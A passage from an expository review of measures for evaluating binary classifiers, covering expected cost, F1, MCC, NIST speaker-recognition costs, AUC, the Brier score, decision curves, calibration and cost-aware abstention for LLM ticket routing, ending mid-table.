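where *t* is the decision threshold. For a threshold of 1/11 the weight on false positives is 1/10, so A has a net benefit of 0.060 − 0.0018 = 0.058 and B has 0.090 − 0.009 = 0.081. Ferrer rewrites net benefit as the prevalence minus an expected cost, with a miss costing 1 and a false alarm *t*/(1 − *t*). On a given test set it therefore ranks systems exactly as expected cost does at the same cost ratio.

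The two differ in their reference point. A net benefit of zero corresponds to never raising an alarm, which may not be the best fixed decision. Here always raising an alarm has a net benefit of 0.01, so a system with 0.005 would look useful but be worse than that policy. Ferrer prefers the normalised cost for this reason. The objection is weaker for decision curves, which plot net benefit over a range of thresholds and usually show both fixed policies next to the system. Net benefit also has a convenient unit. B's advantage of 0.023 is equivalent to finding 23 more positives per 1,000 cases with no extra false alarms.

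### The case against the F-beta score

*Precision* is the share of alarms that are real, 77% for A and 50% for B. *Recall* is the share of positives that the system finds, 60% for A and 90% for B. The F-beta score combines them as

*F*β = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall),

and F1 is the version with β = 1. Ferrer's argument against it starts from the same formula in terms of counts:

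1 − *F*β = (β² × misses + false alarms) / (β² × positives + alarms raised).

The numerator of 1 − Fβ is a total cost in which a miss counts as β² false alarms. The denominator includes the number of alarms raised, right or wrong, so if two systems have the same cost, the one that raises more alarms gets the higher Fβ. Ferrer compares three systems that each make 90 errors on a test set with 100 positives and 900 negatives. F1 is 0.69 for the system with 90 false alarms and no misses, 0.55 for the one with 45 of each, and 0.18 for the one with 90 misses. Another of Ferrer's examples has the same counts as B. If all errors cost the same, B is as bad as a system that never raises an alarm, because both make 100 errors. Yet B's F1 is 0.64 (Ferrer prints 0.62), far above the 0.18 for a system that flags everything.

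F1 implies a cost for each miss, and that cost depends on how good the systems are rather than on how much harm a miss does. If one system has an F1 of *f*, another has a higher F1 on the same test set exactly when its total cost is lower, counting each miss as (2 − *f*)/*f* false alarms. A's F1 of 0.67 makes a miss cost about 2 false alarms, which is below the break-even ratio of 2.4, so A beats B. The implied cost falls towards 1 for a nearly perfect system and is about 10 for a system with an F1 of 0.18. In a large set of possible confusion matrices, Ferrer found that, among the better systems, F1 agreed more closely with expected cost when a miss cost 2 than when it cost 1, and the formula explains this pattern. Ferrer recommends choosing the cost of a miss openly. *No Need for Ad-Hoc Substitutes* (Ferrer, 2025) makes the same case for expected cost in a peer-reviewed journal.

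The best reply is *The Optimal Ranking Tradeoffs Between Two Ranking Scores in Two-Class Classification* (Piérard, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck, 2026), which places F-beta in a family of "ranking scores". Each score in the family assigns an importance to each of the four outcomes in the confusion matrix, then divides the total importance of the correct outcomes by the total importance of all outcomes. Accuracy gives every outcome the same importance. F1 gives 1 to a true positive, 1/2 to a false positive or a false negative, and 0 to a true negative. Earlier work by the same group had shown that every score in the family satisfies a set of axioms for meaningful rankings, so F1 is a legitimate choice of weights and no more ad hoc than accuracy.

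This answers the complaint that the denominator makes F1 rankings arbitrary, but it doesn't show that anyone should want those particular weights. Piérard and colleagues call choosing the weights a "delicate matter" for someone who does not know what the users of a ranking need. They also point out that F1 sometimes ranks systems exactly as precision or recall alone would, although people use it as a compromise between the two. People often defend F1 because it needs no count of true negatives, which a search engine, for instance, could hardly supply, but the total cost of the errors doesn't need that count either.

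### The case against the Matthews coefficient

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between the true labels and the predicted ones. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for guessing. A scores 0.65 and B scores 0.62. Ferrer rewrites it as a product:

MCC = (1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate) × √[π(1 − π) / (*q*(1 − *q*))],

where π is the prevalence and *q* is the share of cases on which the system raises an alarm. The first factor depends only on the balanced error rate, and it favours B, by 0.80 to 0.58. The square root is 1.12 for A and 0.78 for B, which is enough to reverse the order. It is smallest when a system raises an alarm on half the cases, and Ferrer sees no reason to mark a system down for that. On a test set of 500 positives and 500 negatives, a system with 125 misses and 125 false alarms scores 0.50. One with no misses and 250 false alarms scores 0.58, although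 it makes the same number of errors and the classes are perfectly balanced.

Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, argue that the MCC is high only when a system does well in all four cells of the confusion matrix, while accuracy and F1 can greatly overstate performance on unbalanced data. Chicco and colleagues extend the argument to balanced accuracy (1 minus the balanced error rate), which can seriously mislead someone who looks at nothing else. They consider a classifier that finds 99% of positives and correctly rejects 95% of negatives when positives are very rare. At a prevalence of one in 1,000, its balanced accuracy would be 97%, but only 2% of its alarms would be real, and its MCC would be 0.14.

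A high MCC is therefore good evidence that a system does well on every count, which is useful to a researcher with no application in mind. It helps less in choosing between A and B, since neither does well on every count. Chicco and colleagues also concede that MCC depends on the prevalence in the test set, and that it may be best to ignore MCC when this prevalence is arbitrary. A positive MCC doesn't mean that a system is worth using. At a prevalence of 1%, B's MCC is 0.26 because its alarms carry some information, but at a cost ratio of 10, ignoring them has a lower expected cost.

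With more than two classes, people often compute an F1 for each class and average the results. Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström (2024), in *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems*, object that this treats the single decision made for each case as several separate detection problems, and that different ways of averaging can lead to different conclusions. Expected cost doesn't require averaging over classes, though it needs a larger cost matrix than in the two-class case.

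### Speaker recognition

Speech processing, especially speaker recognition, is the only field Ferrer knows of where expected cost is standard practice. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run evaluations of speaker recognition since 1996. In each trial, a system gets a sample of a target person's speech and must decide whether that person is speaking in a second recording.

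*NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation Chronicles* (Przybocki, Martin and Le, 2006) gives the costs NIST used at the time as 10 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm, with a prevalence of 1% for target trials. B did worse than never raising an alarm under these conditions. NIST chose the 1%, which did not match the share of target trials in the test data, to reflect "application scenarios of possible interest", and put it into the formula as one would a deployment prevalence. NIST also divided the result by 0.1, the cost of answering "no" every time.

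Many researchers prefer the *equal error rate*, which is the error rate at the threshold where misses and false alarms are equally frequent. B is at that point, so its equal error rate is 10%. Przybocki and colleagues give two reasons for not relying on it. NIST was interested in uses where false alarms must be much rarer than misses, and the equal error rate is calculated as if somebody had already found the right threshold. NIST's main score used the system's own decisions. The evaluators could also calculate the lowest cost that any threshold would have given, and the gap between that cost and the main score showed how well the system had set its threshold.

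NIST has since changed the parameters. *The 2021 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (2022) reports equal costs for the two errors and an average over two prevalences, 1% and 5%. For the evaluation that followed, NIST (2024) kept the equal costs and set the prevalences at 1% and 0.5%. The normalised cost at each prevalence is then

miss rate + β × false-alarm rate,

where β is the ratio of non-targets to targets, 99 or 199. (This β has no connection with the one in F-beta.) Under the settings of the early 2000s the same weight was 9.9.

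Under the 2024 rules, systems report the logarithm of a *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the recording is if the target is speaking than if not. NIST makes the decisions itself, accepting a match when the ratio exceeds 99 or 199, so poorly calibrated ratios worsen a system's score. NIST also divides the audio trials into eight groups by the speaker's gender, whether the two recordings come from the same kind of source, and whether they are in the same language. The final score is the average over the groups, so a rare type of trial counts as much as a common one.

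These settings put a heavy weight on false alarms. With the average of the two weights, 149, A would score 0.4 + 149 × 0.02 ≈ 3.4 and B would score 15. A system that misses 40% of targets beats one that always answers "no" only if it raises fewer than about four false alarms per 1,000 non-target trials.

*The 2024 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Greenberg, Diduch and colleagues, 2025) reports that 11 teams from 26 sites took part in the evaluation, which was still the most recent in the series in 2026, according to Odyssey 2026's *NIST SRE24 Deeper Analysis*. The *TidyVoice 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2026) departs from NIST's practice by ranking speaker-verification systems by equal error rate and using a detection cost mainly to break ties. That cost is the lowest that any threshold gives on the test data. Ferrer and colleagues consider a threshold found this way unsuitable for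 judging a system whose output is a decision, because nobody can choose a threshold in practice by looking at the answers.

NIST's experience also shows that the costs in an agreed cost function are largely a matter of convention. Ferrer and colleagues note that a false match may be the worse error in a forensic case, while a missed match may be worse when somebody is searching recordings for a person, so no single pair of costs suits both. NIST raised the weight on false alarms at least tenfold between 2006 and 2024, and a system that did well under the old settings could do badly under the new ones. Because NIST publishes the weights, users who face different costs can see that the ranking may not apply to them.

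### Weighted accuracy

One recent proposal tries to keep the familiar look of accuracy. Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers*, define

weighted accuracy = (*w* × positives found + (1 − *w*) × negatives cleared) / (*w* × positives + (1 − *w*) × negatives),

where *w* is the cost of a miss divided by the sum of the costs of a miss and a false alarm. With costs of 10 and 1, *w* is 10/11, and A scores 78% and B 90%. Lombardo and colleagues prove that, if every miss costs the same and every false alarm costs the same, this score is 1 minus the total cost as a share of the highest possible cost, after subtracting the cost of perfect decisions from both. It therefore always ranks systems as total cost does. They also adjust *w* for the prevalence of the population where the system will work, which has the same effect as putting that prevalence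 into Ferrer's formula.

Lombardo and colleagues criticise the habit of balancing a data set before judging a classifier on it. Accuracy on a balanced set agrees with total cost only if the cost of a miss, divided by the cost of a false alarm, equals the number of negatives per positive in the original data. The balanced error rate is correct under the same condition. Lombardo and colleagues conclude that unbalanced classes do not in themselves need fixing.

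Weighted accuracy is harder to interpret than normalised expected cost because the score of a useless system varies. At a prevalence of 10%, always raising an alarm scores 53%, so B's 90% is impressive. At 1%, B still scores 90%, because it errs on a tenth of each class, but never raising an alarm scores 91%. The paper's own illustration has the same problem. With 20 positives, 80 negatives and a miss costing as much as nine false alarms, a classifier with 5 misses and 30 false alarms scores 71%, against 31% for always predicting negative. The paper does not mention that always predicting positive would score 69%. The classifier's normalised expected cost is 0.94, so it is barely worth using.

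Lombardo and colleagues also tested what happens when costs vary from case to case, so that a single cost for a miss is only an average. They used customer data from a telephone company, to predict who would leave, and from a lender, to predict who would default. For each combination in a grid of prevalences and cost ratios, they drew 100 samples of 200 customers, generated 201 sets of predictions for each sample, and checked how closely each measure's ranking matched the ranking by true total cost. Weighted accuracy matched well nearly everywhere. MCC matched well only near the cost ratio that makes balancing correct. F1 matched when misses cost more than that and tended to reverse the order when they cost less. Weighted accuracy failed when a few customers dominated the revenue, roughly when 2% or fewer brought in over 60% of it.

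For each sample in these tests, the researchers flagged every possible number of customers, from none to all 200, choosing them at random. Random errors fall on large and small customers alike, so using an average cost per miss usually gives a total close to the true cost. A trained model may consistently miss the largest accounts, perhaps because it has seen few of them. Its true cost could then be far above the estimate from weighted accuracy, even if revenue isn't concentrated in a few customers.

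## Comparing classifiers when the costs are uncertain

The choice between classifiers A and B depends only on whether a miss costs more than 2.4 times as much as a false alarm, but often nobody knows even that. A company may sell one classifier to hospitals that weigh the two errors differently, a bank's costs change with the economy, and a researcher with a new method may have no particular user in mind. In such cases, one can find which classifier has the lowest expected cost at each cost ratio, or average the expected cost over the ratios that might apply.

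### ROC curves and equal-cost lines

When a classifier gives each case a score, moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. The *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve shows these trades by plotting the hit rate (1 minus the miss rate) on the vertical axis against the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis, with one point for each threshold. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* traces the curve to work on radar detection in the early 1950s, from which it spread to psychology, radiology and later machine learning.

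A is the point (0.02, 0.60) and B is the point (0.10, 0.90). They could be two systems or one system at two thresholds. A system that never raises an alarm is at the bottom left corner, (0, 0), and one that always raises an alarm is at the top right corner, (1, 1).

Two points have the same expected cost if the extra false alarms at one of them cost exactly as much as its extra hits save. Let π be the prevalence and *r* the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm. Points of equal cost then lie on a straight line with slope

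(1 − π) / (π*r*),

and lines further up and to the left are cheaper. The line through A and B has a slope of 0.30/0.08 = 3.75. At a prevalence of 10% that slope corresponds to *r* = 2.4, and at 1% to *r* = 26.4, the two break-even ratios found earlier. The same calculation for the other pairs of neighbouring points gives the cheapest choice at every cost ratio:

| Slope of equal-cost lines | Cheapest choice | Cost ratio at 10% prevalence | Cost ratio at 1% prevalence |
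|---|---|---|---|
| Above 30 | Never raise an alarm | Below 0.3 | Below 3.3 |
| 3.75 to 30 | A | 0.3 to 2.4 | 3.3 to 26.4 |
| 0.11 to 3.75 | B | 2.4 to 81 | 26.4 to 891 |
| Below 0.11 | Always raise an alarm | Above 81 | Above 891 |

The lines joining the four points form the *convex hull*. A system below the hull never has the lowest expected cost, whatever the errors cost. For example, a third classifier with a false-alarm rate of 6% and a hit rate of 70% is below the hull, because tossing a coin for each case to choose between A and B also gives 6% false alarms, but 75% hits.

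In the early 1930s, the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proposed a rule that sets a limit on one error rate and makes the other as low as possible within that limit. The rule doesn't require anyone to state costs, but the threshold still implies a cost ratio, as Hand (2009) points out in *Measuring classifier performance*. A hospital that allows false alarms on up to 10% of healthy patients would choose B over A. At a prevalence of 10%, B has the lowest expected cost only if a miss costs between 2.4 and 81 times as much as a false alarm. If the hospital keeps the same limit for a disease with a prevalence of 1%, both ends of that range are 11 times higher, although nobody may have decided that missing the rarer disease is worse.

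### Cost curves

It is hard to see from a ROC curve how much cheaper one classifier is than another. Drummond and Holte (2000), in *Explicitly Representing Expected Cost*, proposed a different plot, which they developed further in a later paper, *Cost Curves* (2005). Its horizontal axis combines the prevalence and the cost ratio into one number between 0 and 1,

*z* = π*r* / (π*r* + 1 − π),

and its vertical axis is the expected cost as a share of what it would cost to get every case wrong. That share is

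*z* × miss rate + (1 − *z*) × false-alarm rate,

so each point on a ROC curve becomes a straight line. A's line rises from 0.02 at *z* = 0 to 0.40 at *z* = 1, while B's is flat at 0.10, and they cross at *z* = 0.21. With *r* = 10 and a prevalence of 10%, *z* is 0.53, and the plot shows A at 0.22 and B at 0.10. With the same *r* and a prevalence of 1%, *z* is 0.09, and A costs 0.055, never raising an alarm 0.092 and B 0.10.

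The *cost curve* follows whichever line is lowest at each *z*. It contains the same information as the convex hull, but the difference in cost between two classifiers is the vertical distance between their curves. Drummond and Holte also use the plot to show confidence intervals and whether a difference is statistically significant. The curve is optimistic because it assumes the best threshold is always chosen.

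### The area under the ROC curve

People usually want one number, and the most popular is the *area under the ROC curve* (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Calculating it doesn't require choosing a threshold or a cost, so different researchers get the same number from the same data. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013) estimated that over 6,000 scientific papers a year were using AUC. They also say that the Gini coefficient, which is twice the AUC minus 1, is the most widely used measure of credit scorecards in retail banking in the UK and the EU.

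A well-known weakness of the area under the ROC curve is that, when two curves cross, the classifier with the larger area may be worse at every threshold anyone would use. Hand cites a comparison of classifiers on ten data sets, only one of which had a classifier that was best at every threshold.

Hand's main objection goes deeper. It treats AUC as an average cost, and has five steps:

1. Correct decisions cost nothing, and the cost of a wrong one depends only on which kind of error it is. The ratio of the two costs is then all that matters for choosing a threshold.
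2. Someone who knows the ratio will use the threshold with the lowest expected cost.
3. Someone who does not know the ratio can say how likely each value is. They can then judge a classifier by its lowest cost at each ratio, averaged with those likelihoods as weights.
4. The weights depend on the problem, for instance on how bad it is to miss a cancer. They must therefore be the same for every classifier in a comparison.
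5. AUC is a linear function of such an average, but the weights come from the classifier's own scores.

If a classifier's scores are calibrated probabilities, each score is the best threshold for one cost ratio. Hand weights each ratio by how often the classifier gives the corresponding score. With the two costs scaled to add up to 1, the average cost is 2π(1 − π)(1 − AUC).

For example, suppose A and B are separate systems that each output only "alarm" or "no alarm". Each system's ROC curve is then two straight lines that meet at its point, and its AUC is 1 minus its balanced error rate, which is 0.79 for A and 0.90 for B. Of the 922 cases that A clears, 40 are positive, or 4.3%. A threshold of 4.3% is right for someone who thinks a miss is 22 times as bad as a false alarm, and A's AUC gives this ratio 92% of the weight. The other 8% falls on the ratio that matches A's alarms, at which a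 miss is only 0.3 times as bad as a false alarm. For B, 82% of the weight falls on a ratio of 81 and 18% on a ratio of 1. Comparing 0.79 with 0.90 therefore means weighting the errors one way for A and another way for B. Hand compares this to measuring one person's height in inches and another's in centimetres, then looking only at the numbers.

Hand's replacement, the *H measure*, uses the same weights for every classifier. The weights are highest when the two errors are equally bad and fall to zero at the extremes. H runs from 0 for a classifier that cannot separate the classes to 1 for a perfect one. On the test set of 1,000 cases, A's H is 0.43 and B's is 0.32, the opposite of their order by AUC. Hand admits that the choice of default weights is partly arbitrary, and says that anyone who knows something about the costs should use weights that reflect that knowledge.

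### How the user picks the threshold

Two years later, Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011) replied in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*. They accept the mathematics but reject the second step, because they think it "overly optimistic" to suppose that everyone uses the best threshold. Users may never have heard of a ROC curve, and the best threshold on one set of data may not be the best on the next.

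They imagine a user who picks a case at random from the data and uses its score as the threshold, whatever the costs. They also make every division of the total cost between the two errors equally likely. With the two costs scaled to add up to 2, the average cost is

2π(1 − π)(1 − AUC) + (π² + (1 − π)²)/2.

This average cost falls linearly as AUC rises, and the weights on costs no longer depend on the classifier, so the inconsistency disappears. But this user makes poor decisions. Because the threshold doesn't depend on the costs, the average cost is the average error rate. At a prevalence of 10%, the user would get 41% of cases wrong on average, even with an AUC of 1.

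Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2011), in *Threshold Choice Methods*, develop this into a general point. A scoring model has no expected cost until somebody says how the user will turn scores into decisions. They compare a naive Bayes model, which had an AUC of 0.79, with a decision tree, which had an AUC of 0.67, on one data set. They spread the cost evenly over all its possible divisions between the two errors and try three kinds of user:

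| How the user sets the threshold | Naive Bayes | Decision tree | Matching measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always at 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 | Accuracy |
| Equal to the cost proportion | 0.328 | 0.231 | Brier score |
| So that the share of cases called positive equals the cost proportion | 0.188 | 0.248 | AUC |

The *cost proportion* is the cost of one type of error divided by the sum of the costs of both types. The tree has the lower expected cost for the first two users, and naive Bayes has the lower expected cost for the third, who needs only the order of the scores. The third user gets the lowest expected cost in the table with naive Bayes, which ranks cases well but estimates their probabilities poorly. The last column gives the measure that tracks expected cost for each kind of user.

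Hand and Anagnostopoulos answered by separating two situations. In the first, the user compares each case's probability with a threshold. AUC is then inconsistent even if costs are ignored, because it is a linear function of the share of correct decisions averaged over thresholds that differ between classifiers. In the second, outside limits fix the share of cases that can be followed up, as in medical screening or fraud investigation. AUC is consistent there, but only by assuming that a clinic, for example, is as likely to follow up almost nobody as almost everybody. Hand and Anagnostopoulos consider this assumption rarely, if ever, appropriate.

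The two sides agree on the algebra but disagree about what users know and can do. If users have calibrated probabilities and will know their own costs when they act, Hand's second step is reasonable and AUC is the wrong way to choose a classifier. If users can only rank cases and follow up the top of the list, AUC has a sensible meaning, though it would be better to average over only the realistic follow-up rates.

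When the number of follow-ups is fixed, the cost ratio doesn't affect which classifier is best. Suppose a clinic does *K* biopsies and *P* of its patients have cancer. If the biopsies find *T* cancers, there are *K* − *T* false alarms and *P* − *T* misses. If a false alarm costs *c* and a miss costs 1 − *c*, the total cost is *cK* + (1 − *c*)*P* − *T*. Only *T* depends on the classifier, so for any *c* the best one is whichever finds the most cancers among the *K* patients it ranks highest.

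### Averaging over all users of a forecast

A classifier that outputs probabilities allows another way to average over costs. Suppose it gives a probability *q* of bad weather, and many people act on it. In the cost-loss model, let the loss from unprotected bad weather be 1 and the cost of protection be *c*, which differs from person to person. Someone who protects needlessly has a regret of *c*, and someone caught unprotected has a regret of 1 − *c*, because protection would have cost *c*. Each person protects when *q* is at least *c*.

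If the event does not happen, everyone with *c* below *q* has protected for nothing. If the values of *c* are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average regret is

∫ from 0 to *q* of *c* d*c* = *q*²/2.

If the event happens, everyone with *c* above *q* is caught out, and the average regret is

∫ from *q* to 1 of (1 − *c*) d*c* = (1 − *q*)²/2.

Let *y* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. In both cases the average regret is (*y* − *q*)²/2. The mean of (*y* − *q*)² over many cases is the *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. The Brier score is therefore twice the average regret of users whose costs are spread evenly.

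*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* states that the Brier score equals the average regret, but the proof in its appendix gives twice the average regret, which agrees with the calculation above. The error cannot change how classifiers rank, but anyone who used the stated formula to convert a Brier score into money would overstate the loss by a factor of two. Flach and colleagues avoid the problem by making the two costs add up to 2.

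The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, a score for probabilities that is best, on average, when forecasters report what they believe. If a forecaster believes *p* but states *q*, people whose *c* lies between the two do the opposite of what is best for them according to *p*, and everyone else acts as they would have anyway. Misreporting can therefore raise the expected regret but never lower it. This is true however the users are distributed over *c*, so every weighting of the users gives a proper scoring rule. The rule is strict, meaning that any misreport makes the expected score worse, if every range of *c* has some weight.

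Shuford, Albert and Massengill first wrote proper scoring rules as integrals of this kind in 1966. In 1989 Schervish recognised that each integral is an average over two-way decision problems with different cost ratios. Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, derive the same family of scoring rules by starting with decisions. They define the score of a probability as the cost of the decision that would be best if that probability were correct.

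Another common rule, *log loss*, is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to what happened. It comes from integrating the cost over *c* with the weight 1/(*c*(1 − *c*)). If the event does not happen, the integral of *c*/(*c*(1 − *c*)) from 0 to *q* is −ln(1 − *q*). If it does, the integral of (1 − *c*)/(*c*(1 − *c*)) from *q* to 1 is −ln *q*. These are the two values of log loss, with no factor of two.

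Log loss gives 25 times as much weight to *c* = 0.01 as to *c* = 0.5, so it depends much more than the Brier score does on people with extreme costs. In log loss, people for whom a miss is 10 to 100 times as bad as a false alarm have the same total weight as those for whom it is 1 to 10 times as bad. In the Brier score, the first group has 8% of the weight and the second 41%. A forecast probability of zero for an event that then happens has an infinite log loss but a Brier score of 1, the worst possible.

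The choice between these rules can change which classifier scores better. Suppose the probability assigned to each output of A and B is the share of positives among the cases that received it. A's probabilities are then 77% with an alarm and 4.3% without one, and B's are 50% and 1.2%. A has a slightly better Brier score (0.052 against 0.055), but B has a better log loss (0.179 against 0.207). A has the lower expected cost for anyone with *c* above 0.29, which is 71% of people if the values are spread evenly. Log loss gives more weight to people with small *c*, who lose a lot from A's 40 misses. An even spread assumes that half of all users think a false alarm is worse than a miss, so it is not a neutral choice.

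### Decision curves and plausible thresholds

For many medical decisions, that assumption is wrong. *Decision curve analysis*, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006, usually plots net benefit only over the thresholds that doctors and patients might reasonably use. If one model has the highest curve across the whole range, they can choose it without settling on a threshold.

In 2017 Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers used this method to criticise the Brier score. If doctors order a biopsy at somewhere between a 5% and a 20% risk of cancer, they argued, a score that averages over every threshold from 0 to 1 mostly reflects decisions that no doctor would make. They supported this with a simulated disease that affects 20% of patients. *A Consequentialist Critique* repeated the simulation with a million patients, and some of its results are:

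| Test or policy | Brier score (lower is better) | Net benefit at 5% | Net benefit at 20% | Brier score for thresholds of 5% to 20% only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly sensitive test | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Well-calibrated model | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Treat everyone | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Highly specific test | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Treat nobody | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.35 |

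The highly specific test has the best Brier score, but at a threshold of 5% it has a lower net benefit than treating everyone because it misses too many cases. The highly sensitive test has the highest net benefit at that threshold, despite having one of the worst Brier scores.

The last column is the paper's own proposal, which keeps the averaging but limits it to plausible thresholds. Suppose that these run from *a* to *b*. If a stated probability *q* lies outside this range, move it to the nearer end and call the result *q*′. Do the same with the outcome, so that *y*′ is *a* if the event did not happen and *b* if it did. The average regret over the range is then the mean over all cases of

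[(*y* − *q*′)² − (*y* − *y*′)²] / (2(*b* − *a*)).

The paper omits the 2 here as well, so its table shows twice the average regret. Treating nobody misses the 20% of patients who are ill, at an average cost of 0.875 each, or 0.175 per patient rather than 0.35. The paper's formula for the log loss version also has the wrong sign.

A score averaged over a bounded range of thresholds is proper but not strictly proper. If no doctor's threshold is above 20%, forecasts of 30% and 90% lead to the same decision and get the same score. This is reasonable when only the decision matters, but the score cannot show whether probabilities above 20% are accurate, which may matter to a patient who reads them.

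Someone also has to choose the range of thresholds. The paper argues that experts can more easily say which thresholds would be absurdly low or high than describe a whole distribution of costs, which Hand's method requires. Because the results can depend on the range, the paper suggests plotting the regret at each threshold and checking whether the ranking stays the same over a slightly wider range.

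The paper's main example is the drug tamoxifen, which doctors give to healthy women with a raised risk of breast cancer. Recommended risk thresholds for prescribing it include 1.66%, 2% and 3%. The researchers trained a standard machine-learning model and a version modified to target the 2% threshold, and compared both with two simpler models. Over all thresholds the modified model was the worst, with a Brier score of 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others. Between 1.66% and 3% it was the best, with an average regret about 18% lower. The example uses only one data set, and none of the four models was good at separating women who developed breast cancer from those who didn't (their AUCs were between 0.57 and 0.61). Still, it shows that a score covering all thresholds can rank last the model with the lowest regret at the thresholds doctors use.

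The ranking of A and B also depends on the range. If everyone's threshold lies between 5% and 20%, a miss is 4 to 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and B has about half of A's average regret:

| Measure | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.79 | 0.90 | B |
| H measure | 0.43 | 0.32 | A |
| Brier score | 0.052 | 0.055 | A |
| Log loss | 0.207 | 0.179 | B |
| Average regret, thresholds of 5% to 20% | 0.037 | 0.020 | B |

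Averaging net benefit over the range mixes different units, because net benefit equals the prevalence minus regret/(1 − *c*), so its unit changes with the threshold. *A Consequentialist Critique* gives the example of men who agree on the value of surviving prostate cancer but disagree about how bad the side effects of treatment are. Net benefit treats the value of a correctly treated cancer, after side effects, as the same for all of them. Regret with a fixed loss for an untreated cancer lets that value vary, so it makes more sense to average regret over men with different preferences. The case for averaging regret is weaker if the men also disagree about the value of survival, or if treatment harms people who turn out to be healthy more than those with cancer.

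### What researchers report

The same paper surveyed 2,610 papers from the 2024 ICML (machine learning), FAccT (fairness and accountability) and CHIL (health) conferences. A language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, read each paper and listed the measures reported for binary classifiers. Accuracy appeared in 55.8% of the relevant ICML papers and 61.3% of those at FAccT. At CHIL, AUC appeared in 78.8% and accuracy in 33.6%. Fewer than 15% of papers used a proper scoring rule, and at ICML fewer than 5% did.

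The researchers conclude that most papers use measures that do not fit real decisions, which people usually make case by case with uncertain costs. Their counts are probably about right, since a stronger model produced the same pattern and they checked a handful of papers by hand. The conclusion about fit is less secure. The stronger model classified the decisions as overwhelmingly independent of one another, but the researchers left this result out of their summary because it required more complex reasoning. Many ICML papers also introduce methods with no user in mind, and reporting accuracy in them does little harm unless a reader uses it to choose a system.

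### What calibration promises to every user

People with different costs can all share a calibrated forecast. In *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, a survey of the theory, Gopalan and Hu (2025) prove that if a forecast is perfectly calibrated, then for any set of actions and any payoffs, nobody who has only the forecast to go on can do better than to treat it as the true probability. Among the cases where the forecast is 30%, for example, the event happens 30% of the time, so the average payoff of each action is exactly what the user would calculate from the forecast. Conversely, if trusting a forecast is the best policy for every possible user, the forecast is calibrated.

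In their example, carrying an umbrella on a dry day costs 0.1 and being without one in the rain costs 0.9. With true probabilities, the best rule is to carry one when the chance of rain is at least 10%, and the same rule is best with any calibrated forecast, however crude. Somebody organising a garden party can use the same forecast with a different threshold, and the forecaster does not need to know either person's costs.

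The guarantee does not make a forecast useful, as the constant 1.8% chance of a tornado showed. Ferrer and Ramos therefore argue that calibration measures should play no part in comparing systems. Suppose A were overconfident and gave probabilities of 95% with an alarm and 1% without one, when the true shares are 77% and 4.3%. Its Brier score would be 0.056, much better than the 0.090 of a calibrated constant forecast of 10%. Correcting A's probabilities would lower its score to 0.052. Ferrer and Ramos call this reduction *calibration loss* and would use it only to decide whether a system needs correcting.

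The usual measure, *expected calibration error*, is the average gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency. A tiny change in the forecasts can greatly change this error. Suppose it always rains on one type of day and never rains on another, and each type makes up half of all days. A forecast of 50% every day has no calibration error. A forecast of 50.1% on the rainy type and 49.9% on the dry type has an error of 0.499, although everyone who trusts the second forecast does at least as well as they would with the first.

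*Calibration decision loss*, which Hu and Wu introduced and Gopalan and Hu describe, measures how much users can lose by taking forecasts at face value. One user's loss is the gap between the average payoff from doing so and the best average payoff the user could get by reinterpreting the forecasts. The measure is the largest such loss over all possible users, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A small value therefore guarantees that no user loses much, whereas a proper scoring rule averages over users and may hide a large loss for a few.

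Gopalan and Hu show that the calibration decision loss lies between the square of the expected calibration error and twice that error. Both bounds can nearly be reached. If a forecaster always says 50% and the event happens 55% of the time, the calibration error is 0.05 and the decision loss is 0.10, because someone betting at even odds may take the wrong side every time. If the forecasts are spread evenly and each is 5 percentage points too high, the calibration error is still 0.05 but the decision loss is only about 0.0025. Someone who acts on a single threshold is then misled only when the forecast falls just above it, which is rare, and even then the two actions are almost equally good.

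The guarantee also holds only on average over all cases with the same forecast. Gopalan and Hu give the example of a disease forecast that is calibrated for the population as a whole but wrong for patients with a certain medical history. A doctor who treats mainly those patients could lose a lot by trusting it. *Multicalibration* extends the guarantee to a collection of groups, which someone has to choose, by also requiring the forecast to be calibrated within each one.

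## Scoring a language model that may answer or abstain

People sometimes use language models for ordinary classification, and the method described so far applies there unchanged. Gupta (2026), in *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, looked at requests to a company's IT help desk. Each request, or ticket, belongs in one of eight queues, such as hardware, access or purchasing. A system can send a ticket to a queue or pass it to a person to sort by hand. Gupta sets the cost of a correct routing at 0, of the person's time at 1 and of a wrong routing at 5, because somebody still has to sort the ticket after the wrong team has spent time on it. If the system's chosen queue is right with probability *p*, routing costs 5(1 − *p*) on average. Routing therefore costs no more than passing the ticket to a person when *p* is at least 0.8, which is Chow's rule with every cost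 multiplied by 5.

Gupta first trained four conventional classifiers on 33,486 tickets from a public set of 47,837. The simplest, a logistic regression on the words in each ticket, gave these results on 9,567 tickets it had not seen:

| Policy | Tickets routed | Correct among those routed | Cost per ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
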